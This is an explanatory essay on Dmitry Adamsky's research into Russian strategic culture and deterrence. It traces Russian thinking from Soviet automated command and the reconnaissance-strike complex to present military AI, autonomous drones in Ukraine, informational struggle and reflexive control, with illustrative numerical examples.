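# Dmitry Adamsky on Russian military thought about AI, autonomy and cognitive warfare

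## How Adamsky studies Russian strategy

Dmitry (Dima) Adamsky is a professor at Reichman University in Israel who studies how Russia's military and security establishment thinks about war, threats and new weapons. He explains much of what he finds through strategic culture, meaning the beliefs, habits and preferences that shape how a country's security community understands and uses force. According to *Dmitry Adamsky*, a biography that the Estonian defence institute ICDS updated in May 2026, he has also worked in intelligence analysis and strategic planning for the Israeli defence ministry and armed forces, and served as assistant secretary of the committee on Israel's national security concept.

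In *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010), Adamsky compares how Russia, the United States and Israel dealt with the "revolution in military affairs", the change that computers, sensors and precision weapons brought to warfare. That history includes the reconnaissance-strike complex, a system joining sensors, automated command and long-range weapons. *Cross-Domain Coercion* (2015), a paper he wrote for the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), traces Russian thinking from the use of nuclear threats in regional wars to campaigns that combine nuclear, conventional and informational pressure. *Moscow's Syria Campaign* (2018) examines what the Russian military learned from its intervention in Syria. In *The Russian Way of Deterrence* (2023), Adamsky combines such separate studies into what he calls the first comprehensive intellectual history of the Russian approach. The US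 European Command's Russia Strategic Initiative funded the work, according to *Book Review Roundtable* (Kofman, Massicot and colleagues), in which four specialists debate the book. *Quo Vadis, Russian Deterrence?* (2025), an article in the journal *International Security*, examines how the war in Ukraine has affected these ideas.

Adamsky has not devoted a book or article to artificial intelligence. His introduction to the 2023 book never mentions AI, and neither do the abstracts of the 2015, 2018 and 2025 papers, though the papers themselves may mention it in passing. His recent talks were also on other subjects. The research firm NSI (2024) summarised a talk on Russia's mixed results in deterring its adversaries over Ukraine. The Harriman Institute's announcement of *The New Commissars* (2025) describes a lecture on his forthcoming book about political officers, priests and psychologists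 in the Russian military.

Other writers, rather than Adamsky himself, mention AI in connection with his work. Wirtz, reviewing *The Russian Way of Deterrence*, lists it with space and cyberspace as an emerging domain of warfare, but in a sentence about Western theories. Other scholars write directly about Russia and AI. Puranen and Kukkola (2025) compare how China and Russia see AI's effect on military power in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, and Zatsepina (2026) studies AI in nuclear decision-making, using Russia as the case. Adamsky instead describes the ideas and habits that a Russian commander or planner would bring to such technology.

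### What "deterrence" covers in Russian

Coercion changes an opponent's choice through threats or limited force. Its two forms are deterrence, which keeps an opponent from acting, and compellence, which makes an opponent act or stop acting. Both work by persuading the opponent that a course of action will do him more harm than good. Because he could still refuse, Adamsky classes coercion as psychological influence and separates it from physical domination.

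Western theorists began developing deterrence theory in the first decade of the nuclear age and long assumed its principles applied to any state. They commonly divide deterrence into punishment (threatening to harm the opponent in return) and denial (convincing the opponent that an attack will fail). Russian writers mainly distinguish between forceful and non-forceful measures. Dara Massicot, a military analyst who took part in the roundtable, reads Adamsky as showing that Russia has ideas matching punishment but none matching denial. Massicot says denial suits Russia badly because it consumes a great deal of money and equipment, and Russia is a very large country with comparatively small means.

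The official Russian term for all kinds of coercive activity is "strategic deterrence" (*strategicheskoe sderzhivanie*). The root of the English word "deter" means "to frighten", whereas *sderzhivanie* means holding back something already in motion or about to burst out, as a rider restrains a horse or a person holds back tears. The Russian word therefore suggests effort from the start. Adamsky calls the Russian theory and practice "deterrence à la Russe" because Russian writers until recently tended to use "deterrence" for every form of coercion.

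The two usages lead to different accounts of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In Western terms, coercion ended when Russia's threats failed to make Ukraine yield and Moscow went to war. Petersen, another of the reviewers, quotes Adamsky as writing that, by the Russian canon, the invasion was "merely a transition to the forceful stage of coercive pressure". Western theorists would call this compellence, because Moscow wanted to change the status quo. Moscow conveyed its message more through what its troops did than through Kremlin statements. Petersen concludes that Russian "deterrence" failed when force did not make Ukraine submit, not when war broke out.

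The example also stretches the concept of coercion, which Adamsky places somewhere between diplomacy and the massive use of brute force. A full-scale invasion is hard to call a limited use of force. One can reply that Moscow planned a quick operation with a comparatively light footprint and expected to rely heavily on subversion. Still, if the term covers peacetime signalling, compellence and an invasion, it is hard to say what it excludes. Adamsky himself remarks that the term is broad enough for nearly any definition and that even Russian officials use the vocabulary inconsistently.

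### Reading Russian military writing

Adamsky relies largely on what Russian professionals write for one another: doctrine, military journals, and the work of officers, officials, academics and think-tank experts. These people belong to competing organisations, and some are closer to power than others, so he sets out to specify who is writing and how far the text reflects formal doctrine or policy. For about a decade from the late 1990s, for example, General Staff officers and experts at government-affiliated institutes argued in print over whether small nuclear strikes could stop a conventional war. They were exploring ideas and making recommendations, and their conclusions often contradicted each other, so a reader who took one of their articles for Russian policy would have been wrong. The 2014 military doctrine, by contrast, gave official standing to "non-nuclear deterrence", an idea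 that had circulated among the experts for years.

Even when a text has official standing, the armed forces may not be able to do what it describes. Adamsky says that Russian theories often mix description with aspiration, and he treats the gap between theory and practice as a recurring trait of the tradition. Michael Kofman, who introduces the roundtable, goes further and warns that foreign readers can become enamoured of how complete a Russian concept looks on paper, especially when they have little information about how it is carried out. Pavel Baev, in PRIO's review of *The Russian Way of Deterrence* (2024), doubts that the sophistication carries over into practice at all. He argues that Russian coercion has become cruder since the invasion, relying on disinformation, clumsy sabotage and bluffs rather than the calculated moves across several domains that Adamsky had envisaged.

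Adamsky keeps to Russian terms where he can and says when he introduces one of his own. "Cross-domain coercion" is his English rendering of "strategic deterrence". Kofman considers coining terms risky in area studies, where the aim is to convey the exact meaning of the original. He notes that Russian writers match their methods to the type of war or phase of confrontation and mostly avoid speaking of "domains". He cites the "Gerasimov Doctrine" as a warning, and counts that label among the "analytical confections" of the past decade. Ifri used the label, in quotation marks, in its summary of Adamsky's 2015 paper.

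Keeping the Russian word also leaves its meaning open to dispute, even between scholars who read Russian sources closely. Adamsky takes *prinuzhdenie*, literally compulsion, to be close to intimidation in practice. Massicot thinks it is closer to the Western idea of compellence, and points to Russian pilots and ships that manoeuvre dangerously close to foreign aircraft and vessels to make them leave an area.

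Adamsky takes this care over words to avoid mirror imaging, the assumption that others reason as we do. An analyst who interprets Russian conduct through a supposedly universal logic of deterrence may misread a signal, and Adamsky names inadvertent escalation as one possible result. Kofman cites his own mistake as an example. Before February 2022, he and other analysts lacked good information on the Russian war plan, so they filled the gaps with what would have made sense given the available forces and Ukraine's capabilities. The actual campaign differed sharply from what they had pictured.

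### How much culture explains

Adamsky looks for the origins of the Russian concept of deterrence in habits of thought that are older than the concept. He says Russian thinkers like to see a problem whole, with every element tied to the rest, which might be why they don't separate deterrence from compellence. The military tradition prizes cunning, or using one's own strengths against the enemy's weak points, and this favours a mixture of tools. Russian theory also treats strategy as a permanent struggle in which peace and war differ only in intensity, so a strategist who thinks this way has no reason to stop "deterring" once fighting begins. Adamsky words these links cautiously, with "apparently" and "might". He shows that the concept resembles these general traits, which is weaker evidence than showing that the traits caused it.

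The political scientist Cynthia Roberts's main complaint is that Adamsky's book describes Russian coercion better than it explains it. She says he tends to "over-complexify the case while under-specifying causal relationships", and she questions his claim that an actor's coercion must be viewed through its strategic culture. If culture matters so much, Russian coercion should differ visibly from other countries' in its substance and results, and she sees too little of that. Putin's nuclear messages can be compared with those of Eisenhower, who believed that implicit nuclear threats had worked on China and the Soviet Union, and Nixon, who drew on that lesson and tried to look reckless enough to be believed. Roberts lists several possible reasons why the Kremlin has so far held back from even limited nuclear use, including battlefield conditions, fear of retaliation or uncontrolled escalation,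 and the consequences of breaking a taboo. Researchers can test these hypotheses against one another without a theory of Russian culture.

Roberts's most damaging evidence against the idea of strategic culture comes from its history. The political scientist Jack Snyder wrote the landmark paper on the subject in 1977 for the research institute RAND. He defined strategic culture as the sum of the ideas, emotional responses and habits that members of a national community learn from one another, and he used it to suggest why Soviet strategists rejected the American notion of a limited nuclear war. The historical record later pointed to a simpler explanation. Roberts reports that Soviet forces could not carry out controlled, limited strikes on military targets until the 1980s, so they prepared for war on a massive scale. Snyder gave up the cultural account and came to call culture "an explanation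 of last resort".

Adamsky's own history of the same period puts more weight on ideas. Soviet theorists worked within a different intellectual system, dismissed bargaining during a nuclear war as false metaphysics, and faced a professional ban on studying limited nuclear war. The two accounts are partly compatible. Missing capabilities can explain why the Soviet Union had no limited nuclear options, but not why Russian officers, who badly wanted such options by the 1990s, had to look for a theory in Western books. They had to because of the earlier ban on studying the subject. The officers wanted these options because Russia's conventional forces were weak after the Soviet collapse, so inherited ideas shaped their response to the military balance but did not prompt it.

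That episode bears on another worry, raised by Kofman, a sympathetic reader. He cautions that explanations from national ideas and history tend towards essentialism, the treatment of a people as having a fixed nature, and that they account for continuity better than for change. Recent Russian conduct gives him some support. Before 2022, as Petersen recalls, the intervention in Syria looked like the start of a new style of war, fought at a distance and with attention to limiting damage to Russia's own forces. In Ukraine the Russian command accepted enormous losses among its front-line troops. A believer in strategic culture can call this a return to an older pattern, but could equally have called the Syrian style a lasting change had it persisted, so the explanation predicted neither outcome.

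Kofman nevertheless defends a limited use of the cultural lens. As he reads Adamsky, culture is context that adds to an explanation without establishing a cause. It is useful in the minority of cases where an actor's behaviour looks unreasonable or self-defeating, and he counts the 2022 invasion as one. Petersen makes a stronger version of this argument. Russian leaders had access to the same information as Western experts about the costs of invading, and would to some extent have agreed with the experts' assessments, yet they invaded. Petersen concludes that their reasons must lie outside the Western model of a rational calculator.

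That conclusion goes further than the evidence supports, because leaders can share most of the facts and still misjudge the one that matters, in this case how hard Ukraine would fight. Kofman himself notes that American planners made similar assumptions before invading Iraq in 2003, which makes the error seem less distinctively Russian. Petersen wishes Adamsky had also traced the culture to its roots in national identity and in trauma passed down through generations. Such a theory would come closer to the essentialism that Kofman fears, although Petersen credits Adamsky with avoiding determinism and holding the leaders who chose the war responsible for it.

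Adamsky claims less than some of his admirers do. Roberts acknowledges that Adamsky does not treat cultural traits as decisive causes. His history of the concept also gives weight to the late arrival of Western deterrence theory in Russia and the changing state of the Russian armed forces. Adamsky completed the book several months before the invasion of Ukraine, added only preliminary thoughts on the war, and called any conclusions premature until the heavy fighting stopped. He presents the book as a framework for examining evidence from the war once there is enough of it.

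He has since begun to study how the Russian theory is changing. Columbia University's institute of war and peace studies (SIWPS), in its announcement of a talk on *The Russian Way of Deterrence*, describes the war as a reality check for the theory. In the 2025 article, Adamsky offers hypotheses about where the theory is heading and finds that one of Russia's main priorities is a strategy for coercing a non-nuclear opponent of nearly equal strength.

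## From Soviet automated command to military AI

### The military-technical revolution

In the 1970s the Soviet army planned to attack NATO in successive waves, or echelons. The leading divisions would break through the front, and the following ones would advance through the gaps. NATO and the US Army concluded that their defences could not withstand this, and hoped to use microprocessors, lasers and guided munitions to hit the later waves before they reached the fighting. The US Army adopted the idea in its Air-Land Battle doctrine of 1982, and NATO drew up a similar plan.

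The central historical claim of Adamsky's *The Culture of Military Innovation* is that Soviet theorists saw more significance in these weapons than did the Americans who were building them. He documents this in the chapter *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*. From the mid-1970s, Soviet military forecasters argued that a third revolution in warfare had begun, after mechanisation earlier in the century and nuclear missiles in the 1950s, and they called it the military-technical revolution. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff from 1977, gave the idea momentum and insisted that the armed forces needed new forms of operation, not just adjustments to existing methods. Soviet writers assumed that both sides would acquire the new weapons at about the same rate, so the advantage would go to whichever side first worked out how to use them.

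They concluded from this that accurate conventional strikes could approach the effect of tactical nuclear weapons, so a major war might stay non-nuclear. They also concluded that a defender who could hit troops still on the march no longer had to wait for the attack, which blurred the line between defence and offence. They expected automated information processing to shorten the time from planning to decision and from detecting a target to destroying it. The General Staff tried out these ideas in large exercises between 1980 and 1984.

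The United States developed the technology before the theory. In 1978 the Pentagon's research agency DARPA combined its work on sensors, guided weapons and targeting in a project named Assault Breaker. According to *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs*, the book's American chapter, most of the defence establishment saw the results as a way of making existing forces more effective, even though the CIA had circulated a translation of a major Soviet work on the subject in 1974. US intelligence followed the Soviet debate closely but still predicted that no combination of the new technologies would revolutionise warfare in the foreseeable future. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, and his colleague Andrew Krepinevich did not circulate their memorandum on a "revolution in military affairs" until the early 1990s.

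The military historian Azar Gat objects that the Western doctrines date from the same years as the Soviet theory. William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, also seems to have recognised the change, saying in 1978 that precision weapons had "the potential for revolutionizing warfare". Adamsky calls Gat's argument persuasive but answers that the Americans had not yet asked what the weapons meant for organisation, operations or the nature of war. This narrows the claim to the Soviet theorists having been first to describe a general break in warfare, since the Americans already had a workable idea of what to do with the weapons.

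Adamsky traces the Soviet theory to two Soviet discussions, one about the future of war that began before the new Western doctrines and another about how to counter them. He considers both necessary to the final theory. Soviet journals attributed the idea of the reconnaissance-strike complex to the US military, and a Soviet military dictionary listed it as a foreign term, but American analysts regarded it as a purely Soviet invention. According to American accounts, Soviet observers of the Assault Breaker tests had given the US military far more credit than it deserved.

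### Why the theory came first in Moscow

Adamsky explains the difference through cognitive style, the way people habitually perceive and organise information. The theoretical chapter of *The Culture of Military Innovation* draws on cultural psychology to contrast holistic-dialectical and logical-analytical thinking. Holistic thinkers attend to the whole field, look for relationships and expect contradiction and change. Analytical thinkers isolate an object, assign it to a category and apply rules to it. A holistic thinker should therefore notice sooner that a guided missile, a radar and a computer together change how armies fight, where an analytical thinker would see only an improved missile. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Sunday Book Review* (2010) describes the Soviets as able to "grasp the forest even in the absence of the trees".

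Adamsky argues that holistic thinking is more common in collectivist, hierarchical societies where people communicate indirectly, and he places Russia among them. He adds that a culture's position is relative and does not determine how any one person reasons. That qualification is needed because several Americans saw the revolution coming. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter campaigned through the 1980s for the Pentagon to take precision weapons more seriously, and General William Odom recognised the importance of the Soviet theory.

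Adamsky's own history offers explanations that need no theory of cognition. Soviet officers already had the "deep operations" theory of the 1930s, associated with Marshal Tukhachevsky, which called for striking an enemy through the full depth of his forces. The new technology gave them a means of doing it. The US Army began to think seriously about operations on that scale only after its poor performance in Vietnam. Marxism also helped. Puranen and Kukkola note that Soviet scholars tied changes in the character of war to changes in technology and the means of production, so they were trained to look for revolutions. These influences can be called cultural, but they were recorded in textbooks and doctrine, so a historian can trace them more easily than a national style of thought.

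Adamsky also describes how Soviet theory ran ahead of the means to apply it, so that the revolution was never fully put into practice. He gives political reasons, including Ogarkov's feud with Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov, which ended with Ogarkov's removal as chief of the General Staff in September 1984, and Gorbachev's later turn to a defensive posture. The economy was the more fundamental obstacle. Ogarkov wrote in the mid-1980s that the new weapons were not yet available in large enough numbers. In Afghanistan the Soviet army had some reconnaissance, some command systems and plenty of firepower, but managed to link them in only a few local operations.

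### Inside the reconnaissance-strike complex

Soviet theorists wanted that link because mobile targets were becoming harder to catch. An enemy who moves often and hides well leaves little time between discovery and escape. Their answer was the reconnaissance-strike complex, which was to draw on sensors on the ground, in the air and in space. It works in five steps:

1. A sensor, such as a drone or radar, detects a possible target.
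2. Staff or software combine the sighting with other data, to establish what the object is and where it is. This is data fusion.
3. A commander decides whether to attack, how urgent the target is and which weapon to use.
4. A unit launches the weapon, and it travels to the target.
5. A sensor looks again to assess the damage, and the commander decides whether to repeat the strike.

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A drone spots a rocket launcher that will drive away 15 minutes after the drone begins observing it.

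| Step | Minutes, manual | Minutes, automated |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detection | 1 | 1 |
| Data fusion | 5 | 1 |
| Command decision | 12 | 2 |
| Launch and flight | 6 | 6 |
| **Time to impact** | **24** | **10** |
| Damage assessment | 3 | 3 |

With manual procedures, the missile lands nine minutes late. At 30 kilometres an hour, the launcher could by then be anywhere within 4.5 kilometres, an area of about 64 square kilometres. A faster missile does not help, because even one that arrived instantly would strike at minute 18, which is too late. Automating only the data fusion cuts the total to 20 minutes, which is still too slow, but automating only the decision cuts it to 14, just in time.

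However, automation leaves the commander two minutes instead of twelve to notice that the "launcher" is a decoy or a civilian lorry. If the first missile missed, damage assessment would take three minutes, a new decision two, and launch and flight six, so even with automation a second missile would land at minute 21, after the launcher had left.

A designer could also leave headquarters as it is and give the missile its own camera and recognition software, so that it searches the 64 square kilometres itself. This is the kind of autonomy that matters most for weapons, because the munition selects the target without a human decision at that moment. Ogarkov's contemporaries expected the new technology to strengthen central control, but an autonomous munition moves the final decision far from the centre.

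### Lessons from Syria

Russia's intervention in Syria from 2015 let its forces try out modern sensors, drones and command systems in combat. In his 2018 paper, Adamsky argues that the experience "may leave a major imprint" on Russian strategic thought and operational art. Other researchers provide more specific evidence on unmanned systems and command.

MITRE's *Russian Lessons Learned in Syria* (2020) lists lessons on using robots and unmanned vehicles in cities, disrupting enemy signals and defending bases against drone attacks. It describes how the Russian military worked these lessons into manuals and discussed them at conferences. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Russian Military's Lessons Learned in Syria* reports that Russia was changing command and control, among other areas, and refined the changes in exercises after 2015.

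Chatham House, the London policy institute, reported in 2021 that the Uran-9, a remotely operated armoured robot the size of a small tank, repeatedly lost communication with its operator in Syria in 2018 and could not fire effectively on the move. The institute still thought the failure was valuable to Russia because it showed what needed fixing and because combat trials produce data for training software.

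The early fighting in Ukraine showed that little of this amounted to a working reconnaissance-strike complex. CEPA's *Adaptation Under Fire* describes broken communications, unclear areas of responsibility and poor choice of targets. Some analysts cited there report that Russian planners fired Iskander-M ballistic missiles at small groups of soldiers but only a few cruise missiles at large airfields. Russia had the weapons, so these failures occurred in the second and third steps. Faster software would have fixed only some of them, because a computer applying a bad rule for ranking targets would still choose poor targets.

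Cheap drones later improved the first step. According to TRADOC (2025), the US Army's training and doctrine command, Russian ground forces refined the reconnaissance-strike complex by using small drones to find priority targets for artillery and precision weapons. Chatham House reports that Russian forces had already used drones to direct artillery against four Ukrainian brigades in July 2014.

### AI as a stronger version of old methods

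Chatham House found in 2021 that Russian writers mostly discussed AI as a way to enable and amplify methods Russia already used, such as electronic warfare, reconnaissance and artillery fire. It called this approach evolutionary and pragmatic, and contrasted it with American optimism about technology. The finding is more modest than would be expected if Adamsky's account of the 1970s described a lasting Russian way of thinking, because Russian theorists should then be treating AI as another revolution and designing new forms of war around it. However, Chatham House also cited scholars who find a more revolutionary strand in Russian writing on information warfare.

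The Bylina electronic-warfare system is an example of this amplification. According to news reports cited by Chatham House, Bylina identifies radios, radars and satellites as targets, decides how to suppress them and which jamming stations to use, and sends the orders to battalion and company command posts. It automates decisions as the reconnaissance-strike complex does, but uses jammers instead of missiles. Observers spotted the system in Ukraine's Donbas region in 2018, and in 2020 a Russian newspaper reported plans to deliver it to units by 2025. The same newspaper reported an expert forecast that the system, which was not yet in general service, would make electronic warfare 40 to 50 per cent more efficient.

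Current Russian military thought also descends less directly from Ogarkov than the resemblance suggests. Puranen and Kukkola write that it remains rooted in Soviet military science, but that these foundations have become increasingly distorted. After 1991 Russian scholars lost the Marxist explanation of military change. In the 2000s they borrowed heavily from Western ideas about networked forces and information superiority, and by the late 2010s several rival views of future war were circulating. CSDS (2025), a Brussels research centre, argues that the Russian military never properly assimilated the Western concepts it imported. Since the Americans had earlier learned from Soviet theory, some of what looks like an unbroken Russian tradition probably returned to Russia through American work.

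Official interest in military AI is nevertheless strong. Puranen and Kukkola report that Russia made AI a priority of its arms programme for 2027–2033 and that in 2022 the defence ministry adopted a concept for the military use of AI. They caution that debates in military journals do not fully match what the ministry and the armed forces prepare for. The forces kept buying weapons for limited high-technology wars and nuclear deterrence while theorists wrote about victory through information.

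The war in Ukraine has prompted almost no rethinking of Russian military concepts, according to Petersen, Schwartz and Rosa-Hernandez (2025), who studied Russian military journals, think-tank publications and official doctrine for the American research organisation CNA. Russian writers accept that constant surveillance and precise fire have made the battlefield "transparent", so that an armoured force cannot gather without being seen and hit. They conclude that Russia should blind the enemy's sensors, enlarge the army and restore manoeuvre. They hold that the old concepts were right and blame the failures on poor planning and Western aid to Ukraine. They present AI as one of the technical remedies, along with new uncrewed systems and tactical innovations. The study calls this confirmation bias and "technological fetishism".

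These findings only partly support Adamsky's account. The concepts have lasted, and the forces still can't fully put them into practice. But Ogarkov had argued that new technology made old forms of operation obsolete, while his successors hope that it will save those forms. Adamsky found that adding advanced equipment to an unchanged idea of war was typical of the Americans in the 1970s. Either the holistic style has faded, or it was never as deeply Russian as his theory requires and owed more to Ogarkov and the officers he promoted.

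### Autonomy from the workshop

Weapons have meanwhile changed faster than the writing in the journals. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar (2026) concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat. Ukrainian specialists who took apart intercepted V2U drones found a computer capable of running recognition and decision software, but no communication equipment through which an operator could control them. The drones flew through jamming, appeared to choose their own targets, and used visual markings to coordinate in groups. Russia has continued to develop and deploy them despite civilian casualties.

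The missing radio is strong evidence that nobody can approve or cancel an attack once the drone is in the air. It is much weaker evidence of how well the software tells a military target from a civilian one. People still choose where and when to launch, so the human role has moved earlier. In 2021, by contrast, Chatham House reported that all Russian drones and ground robots beyond experimental prototypes were remotely operated, and that planners put more emphasis on teams of soldiers and machines.

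According to Bondar, jamming, GPS denial and heavy losses drove the change. Soviet theorists, by contrast, wanted to save time at headquarters. A drone that works without a radio link solves a local problem but contributes little to a connected system of sensors, commanders and weapons. Bondar therefore describes "functional independence at the tactical edge" and finds that Russia has not achieved autonomy across the whole chain from detection to strike.

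Moscow also opposes a new treaty on autonomous weapons, arguing that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. In December 2024 it was one of three states to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject. Bondar describes Russia's domestic regulation of AI as deliberately soft, combined with growing central control over AI deployment through a National AI Headquarters and a presidential commission.

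Russia still depends on foreign technology, as the Soviet Union did. In the late 1970s US intelligence was tracking Soviet efforts to obtain Western microelectronics, legally and otherwise. Bondar examined 705 AI-relevant components from recovered Russian unmanned systems and found that more than half came from companies headquartered in the United States. American firms accounted for 69 per cent of the memory hardware, 57 per cent of the processors and 38 per cent of the sensors, while China supplied less than 9 per cent of all the components. Most were ordinary commercial electronics, which helps to explain why sanctions have not stopped the flow. Russian developers also adapt freely available American, European and Chinese AI models rather than training large ones from scratch. Unlike Ogarkov, who could not get enough of the technology his theory called for, today's designers start from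 parts and models they can get.

Many of those designers work outside the defence industry. Bondar traces the Molniya drone to civilian engineers and volunteers experimenting at what she calls the "garage" level. The state financed, standardised and mass-produced designs after they had worked in battle. Private drone schools speed up this process by letting operators test new equipment in training and report back to the engineers.

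This is a problem for the cultural theory, because Adamsky writes that new ideas usually come from the top in hierarchical cultures like the one he ascribes to Russia. He can partly defend the theory because his book deals with the speculative phase of innovation, in which officers imagine a new kind of war, while the garage engineers belong to the later phases of experiment and production. The state also decides which of their designs to buy in quantity. SCEEUS's *Russia's Way of War, Part 3* (2025), a collection from a Stockholm research centre, contains evidence for both sides. One contributor, Samuel Bendett, documents how volunteers supplied the army with drones and vehicles, and the limits of their help. Another argues that the Kremlin has returned to a modified Soviet model of running the armed forces.

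The CNA and CSIS findings differ partly because the two studies used different sources. Petersen and colleagues read what military elites publish, much as Adamsky does. Bondar followed more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, including closed groups of engineers and volunteers, and interviewed Ukrainian soldiers. An analyst who relied only on the General Staff's journal would understand well how Russian officers want to restore manoeuvre, but might not have known about the V2U until it appeared.

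## Informational struggle and reflexive control

In Russian theory, jamming, which pushed Russian engineers to build drones that fly without a radio link, is part of a much wider activity called informational struggle. Adamsky describes it in his 2015 paper *Cross-Domain Coercion*, and Public Diplomacy Press and Blog Review's *Quotable* (2016) reprints the relevant part in full. Informational struggle combines electronic warfare, attacks on computer networks, psychological operations and *maskirovka*, the Russian tradition of concealment and deception, into an "informational strike" on how an opponent makes decisions.

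Russian theorists expect the technical and psychological parts of informational struggle to reinforce each other. Suppose hackers shut down a country's bank payments while people receive forged messages saying the government has seized their savings. The outage would make the messages believable, and people who believed them would start a run on the banks.

Russia wages informational struggle in peacetime and in war, and directs it at audiences at home and abroad. State agencies share the work with outsiders such as online "troll armies". Moscow regards its efforts as a response to American information warfare. Adamsky adds that informational struggle is not a codified concept of operations, so his description is partly a reconstruction.

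Adamsky finds three origins for this practice of treating machines and minds together. The first is the work of Soviet theorists in the 1980s, who saw a modern army as a reconnaissance-strike complex that an enemy could defeat by disrupting its decisions instead of destroying its troops. The second is the long Soviet intelligence and military practice of disinformation, propaganda and camouflage. The third is cybernetics, which Soviet scientists defined broadly as the study of how machines, living organisms and societies create, store and use information. Under that definition, a radar network, a general staff and an electorate are all systems that act on information, so one theory can cover attacks on any of them.

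### What binds the threats together

Adamsky compares informational struggle to DNA because it coordinates the other forms of coercion, nuclear and conventional. In *How Can “Deterrence à la Russe” Explain Israel’s October 7 Failure?* (2024), a review of Adamsky's 2023 book, Daniel Rakov calls it the glue between them because coercion depends on communication and cognition. For example, a nuclear exercise influences a foreign government only if officials there notice it and draw the intended conclusion. Rakov also reports that the Russian definition of informational tools includes everything that does not shoot, even diplomacy. Moscow can use such tools constantly and at lower risk because they stay below the accepted legal definitions of war.

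The argument about communication applies to every nuclear power, since an American threat also fails if nobody in Moscow believes it. Adamsky's more distinctive point is that Russian theorists give informational struggle priority over fighting. In their ideal campaign, non-military measures outnumber military ones by four to one, and the early informational phases do more to decide the outcome than the later fighting.

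Vidal (2023), in *Enemy at the Gates*, also studies Russia through strategic culture but ranks informational means lower, as a critical but subordinate part of a broader strategy of coercion. The invasion of Ukraine fits Vidal's ranking better, because Moscow turned to force after informational pressure failed.

### Cyber, cognitive warfare and "mental war"

Western writers usually reserve "cyber" for attacks on computers and networks. In Russia, according to Adamsky, the word at first referred mainly to Western digital attacks on Russian infrastructure. Its meaning later broadened, but it still covers only one part of informational struggle. Russia therefore wants international rules for the whole informational space, and it sees sovereignty there as both cognitive and digital independence.

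"Cognitive warfare" is a mainly Western term. The Institute for the Study of War's *A Primer on Russian Cognitive Warfare* (2025) defines it as influencing an opponent's reasoning, decisions and actions to reach strategic goals with less fighting or none. It partly overlaps with informational struggle. Jamming a radar so that aircraft can slip past belongs to informational struggle, but it is cognitive warfare only if the attacker wants to change what somebody thinks. The Institute also counts missile strikes as cognitive warfare when their purpose is to frighten people, whereas the Russian category that Rakov describes excludes firepower.

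"Mental war" is a Russian expression for a struggle over a society's beliefs and loyalties. *Russia, AI and the Future of Disinformation Warfare* (Wallner, Copeland and Giustozzi, 2025), a study of Russian online discussion of AI for the London defence institute RUSI, includes an example from Telegram. A user was angry that a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex would not confirm that Crimea is Russian, and concluded that the enemy waging the "mental" war was inside the country.

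In 2015, Adamsky uses the terms "informational struggle", "informational warfare" and "reflexive control". He calls the two halves of the struggle "digital-technological" and "cognitive-psychological", and his introduction to the 2023 book likewise refers to the "psychological-cognitive dimensions" of deterrence. His 2015 account of informational struggle does not use the terms "cognitive warfare" or "mental war".

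### Lefebvre's idea

The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Lefebvre worked out how one side might steer the other's choices. In 1967 he defined reflexive control as a process in which one enemy gives another the grounds for making a decision. According to Thomas (2004), Lefebvre developed the idea within the logic of games in which each player reasons about the other's reasoning. The word "reflexive" refers to this mutual reasoning. King explains that the controller builds a model of how the opponent sees the situation.

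A commander using the method begins with that model, including what the opponent believes about him. He then looks for information that would make his preferred choice seem best to the opponent, and delivers it through a channel the opponent trusts. Clifford Reid, whom Shemayev quotes, describes the result as indirect control over the opposing commander's decision process.

Unlike a threat, which fails if the opponent does not recognise it, reflexive control works best when he notices nothing and, in Adamsky's description, believes that he is acting independently.

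### An illustration with one reserve

In an example with invented numbers, a defender has one reserve brigade and expects the main attack in either the north or the south. He loses 10 kilometres of ground if the brigade is on the correct axis and 50 if it is on the wrong one. If he keeps it in the centre, it arrives late either way, and he loses 20.

| Defender's choice | Expected loss if north is 50% likely | If 67% likely | If 80% likely |
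|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Send brigade north | 30 km | 23 km | **18 km** |
| Keep it in the centre | **20 km** | **20 km** | 20 km |
| Send brigade south | 30 km | 37 km | 42 km |

The defender keeps the brigade in the centre when he has no reason to favour either axis. The attacker plans to strike in the south and wants the brigade to go north. If *p* is the probability that the defender gives to a northern attack, he expects to lose 10*p* + 50(1 − *p*) kilometres by moving the brigade north. This falls below 20 once *p* exceeds 0.75, so the attacker has to raise the defender's estimate above that level.

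The attacker broadcasts false radio traffic in the north and parks bridging equipment there. The defender thinks each sign is twice as likely before a northern attack as before a southern one. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, the first sign moves the odds of a northern attack from 1:1 to 2:1, or 67 per cent, and the second moves them to 4:1, or 80 per cent. The defender has reasoned correctly from evidence the attacker supplied. He sends the brigade north, expecting to lose 18 kilometres, and loses 50 when the attack comes in the south.

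The plan depends on the defender's trust in what he sees. If he thinks the attacker would stage the same display before a southern attack, he learns nothing from it and his estimate stays at 50 per cent. If he is sure the display is a cover for a southern attack, he sends the brigade south and loses only 10 kilometres, which leaves the attacker worse off than if he had attempted no deception. The attacker therefore needs to know how suspicious the defender is, which is harder to observe than the brigade's location.

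The parts of an informational strike can also interfere with each other, although Adamsky describes them as complementary. If the attacker jams the defender's receivers in the north, those receivers cannot pick up the false radio traffic.

Russia may have tried something similar in the winter of 2023. It held small exercises with Belarusian forces near the Ukrainian border amid rumours of an assault on western Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War thinks Moscow probably wanted to keep Ukrainian troops in the north and hamper preparations for that summer's counteroffensive. The Ukrainian military had to put effort into disputing the rumours, but the Institute does not report that Ukraine moved or held back any units because of them.

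### When software weighs the signals

If a program fuses the reports and calculates the probability, the attacker has to model the program, including which sensors it uses and how much weight it gives each one. Reflexive control extends easily to this case because the theory covers technical data as well as ideas, as *Applying Principles of Reflexive Control in Information and Cyber Operations* explains.

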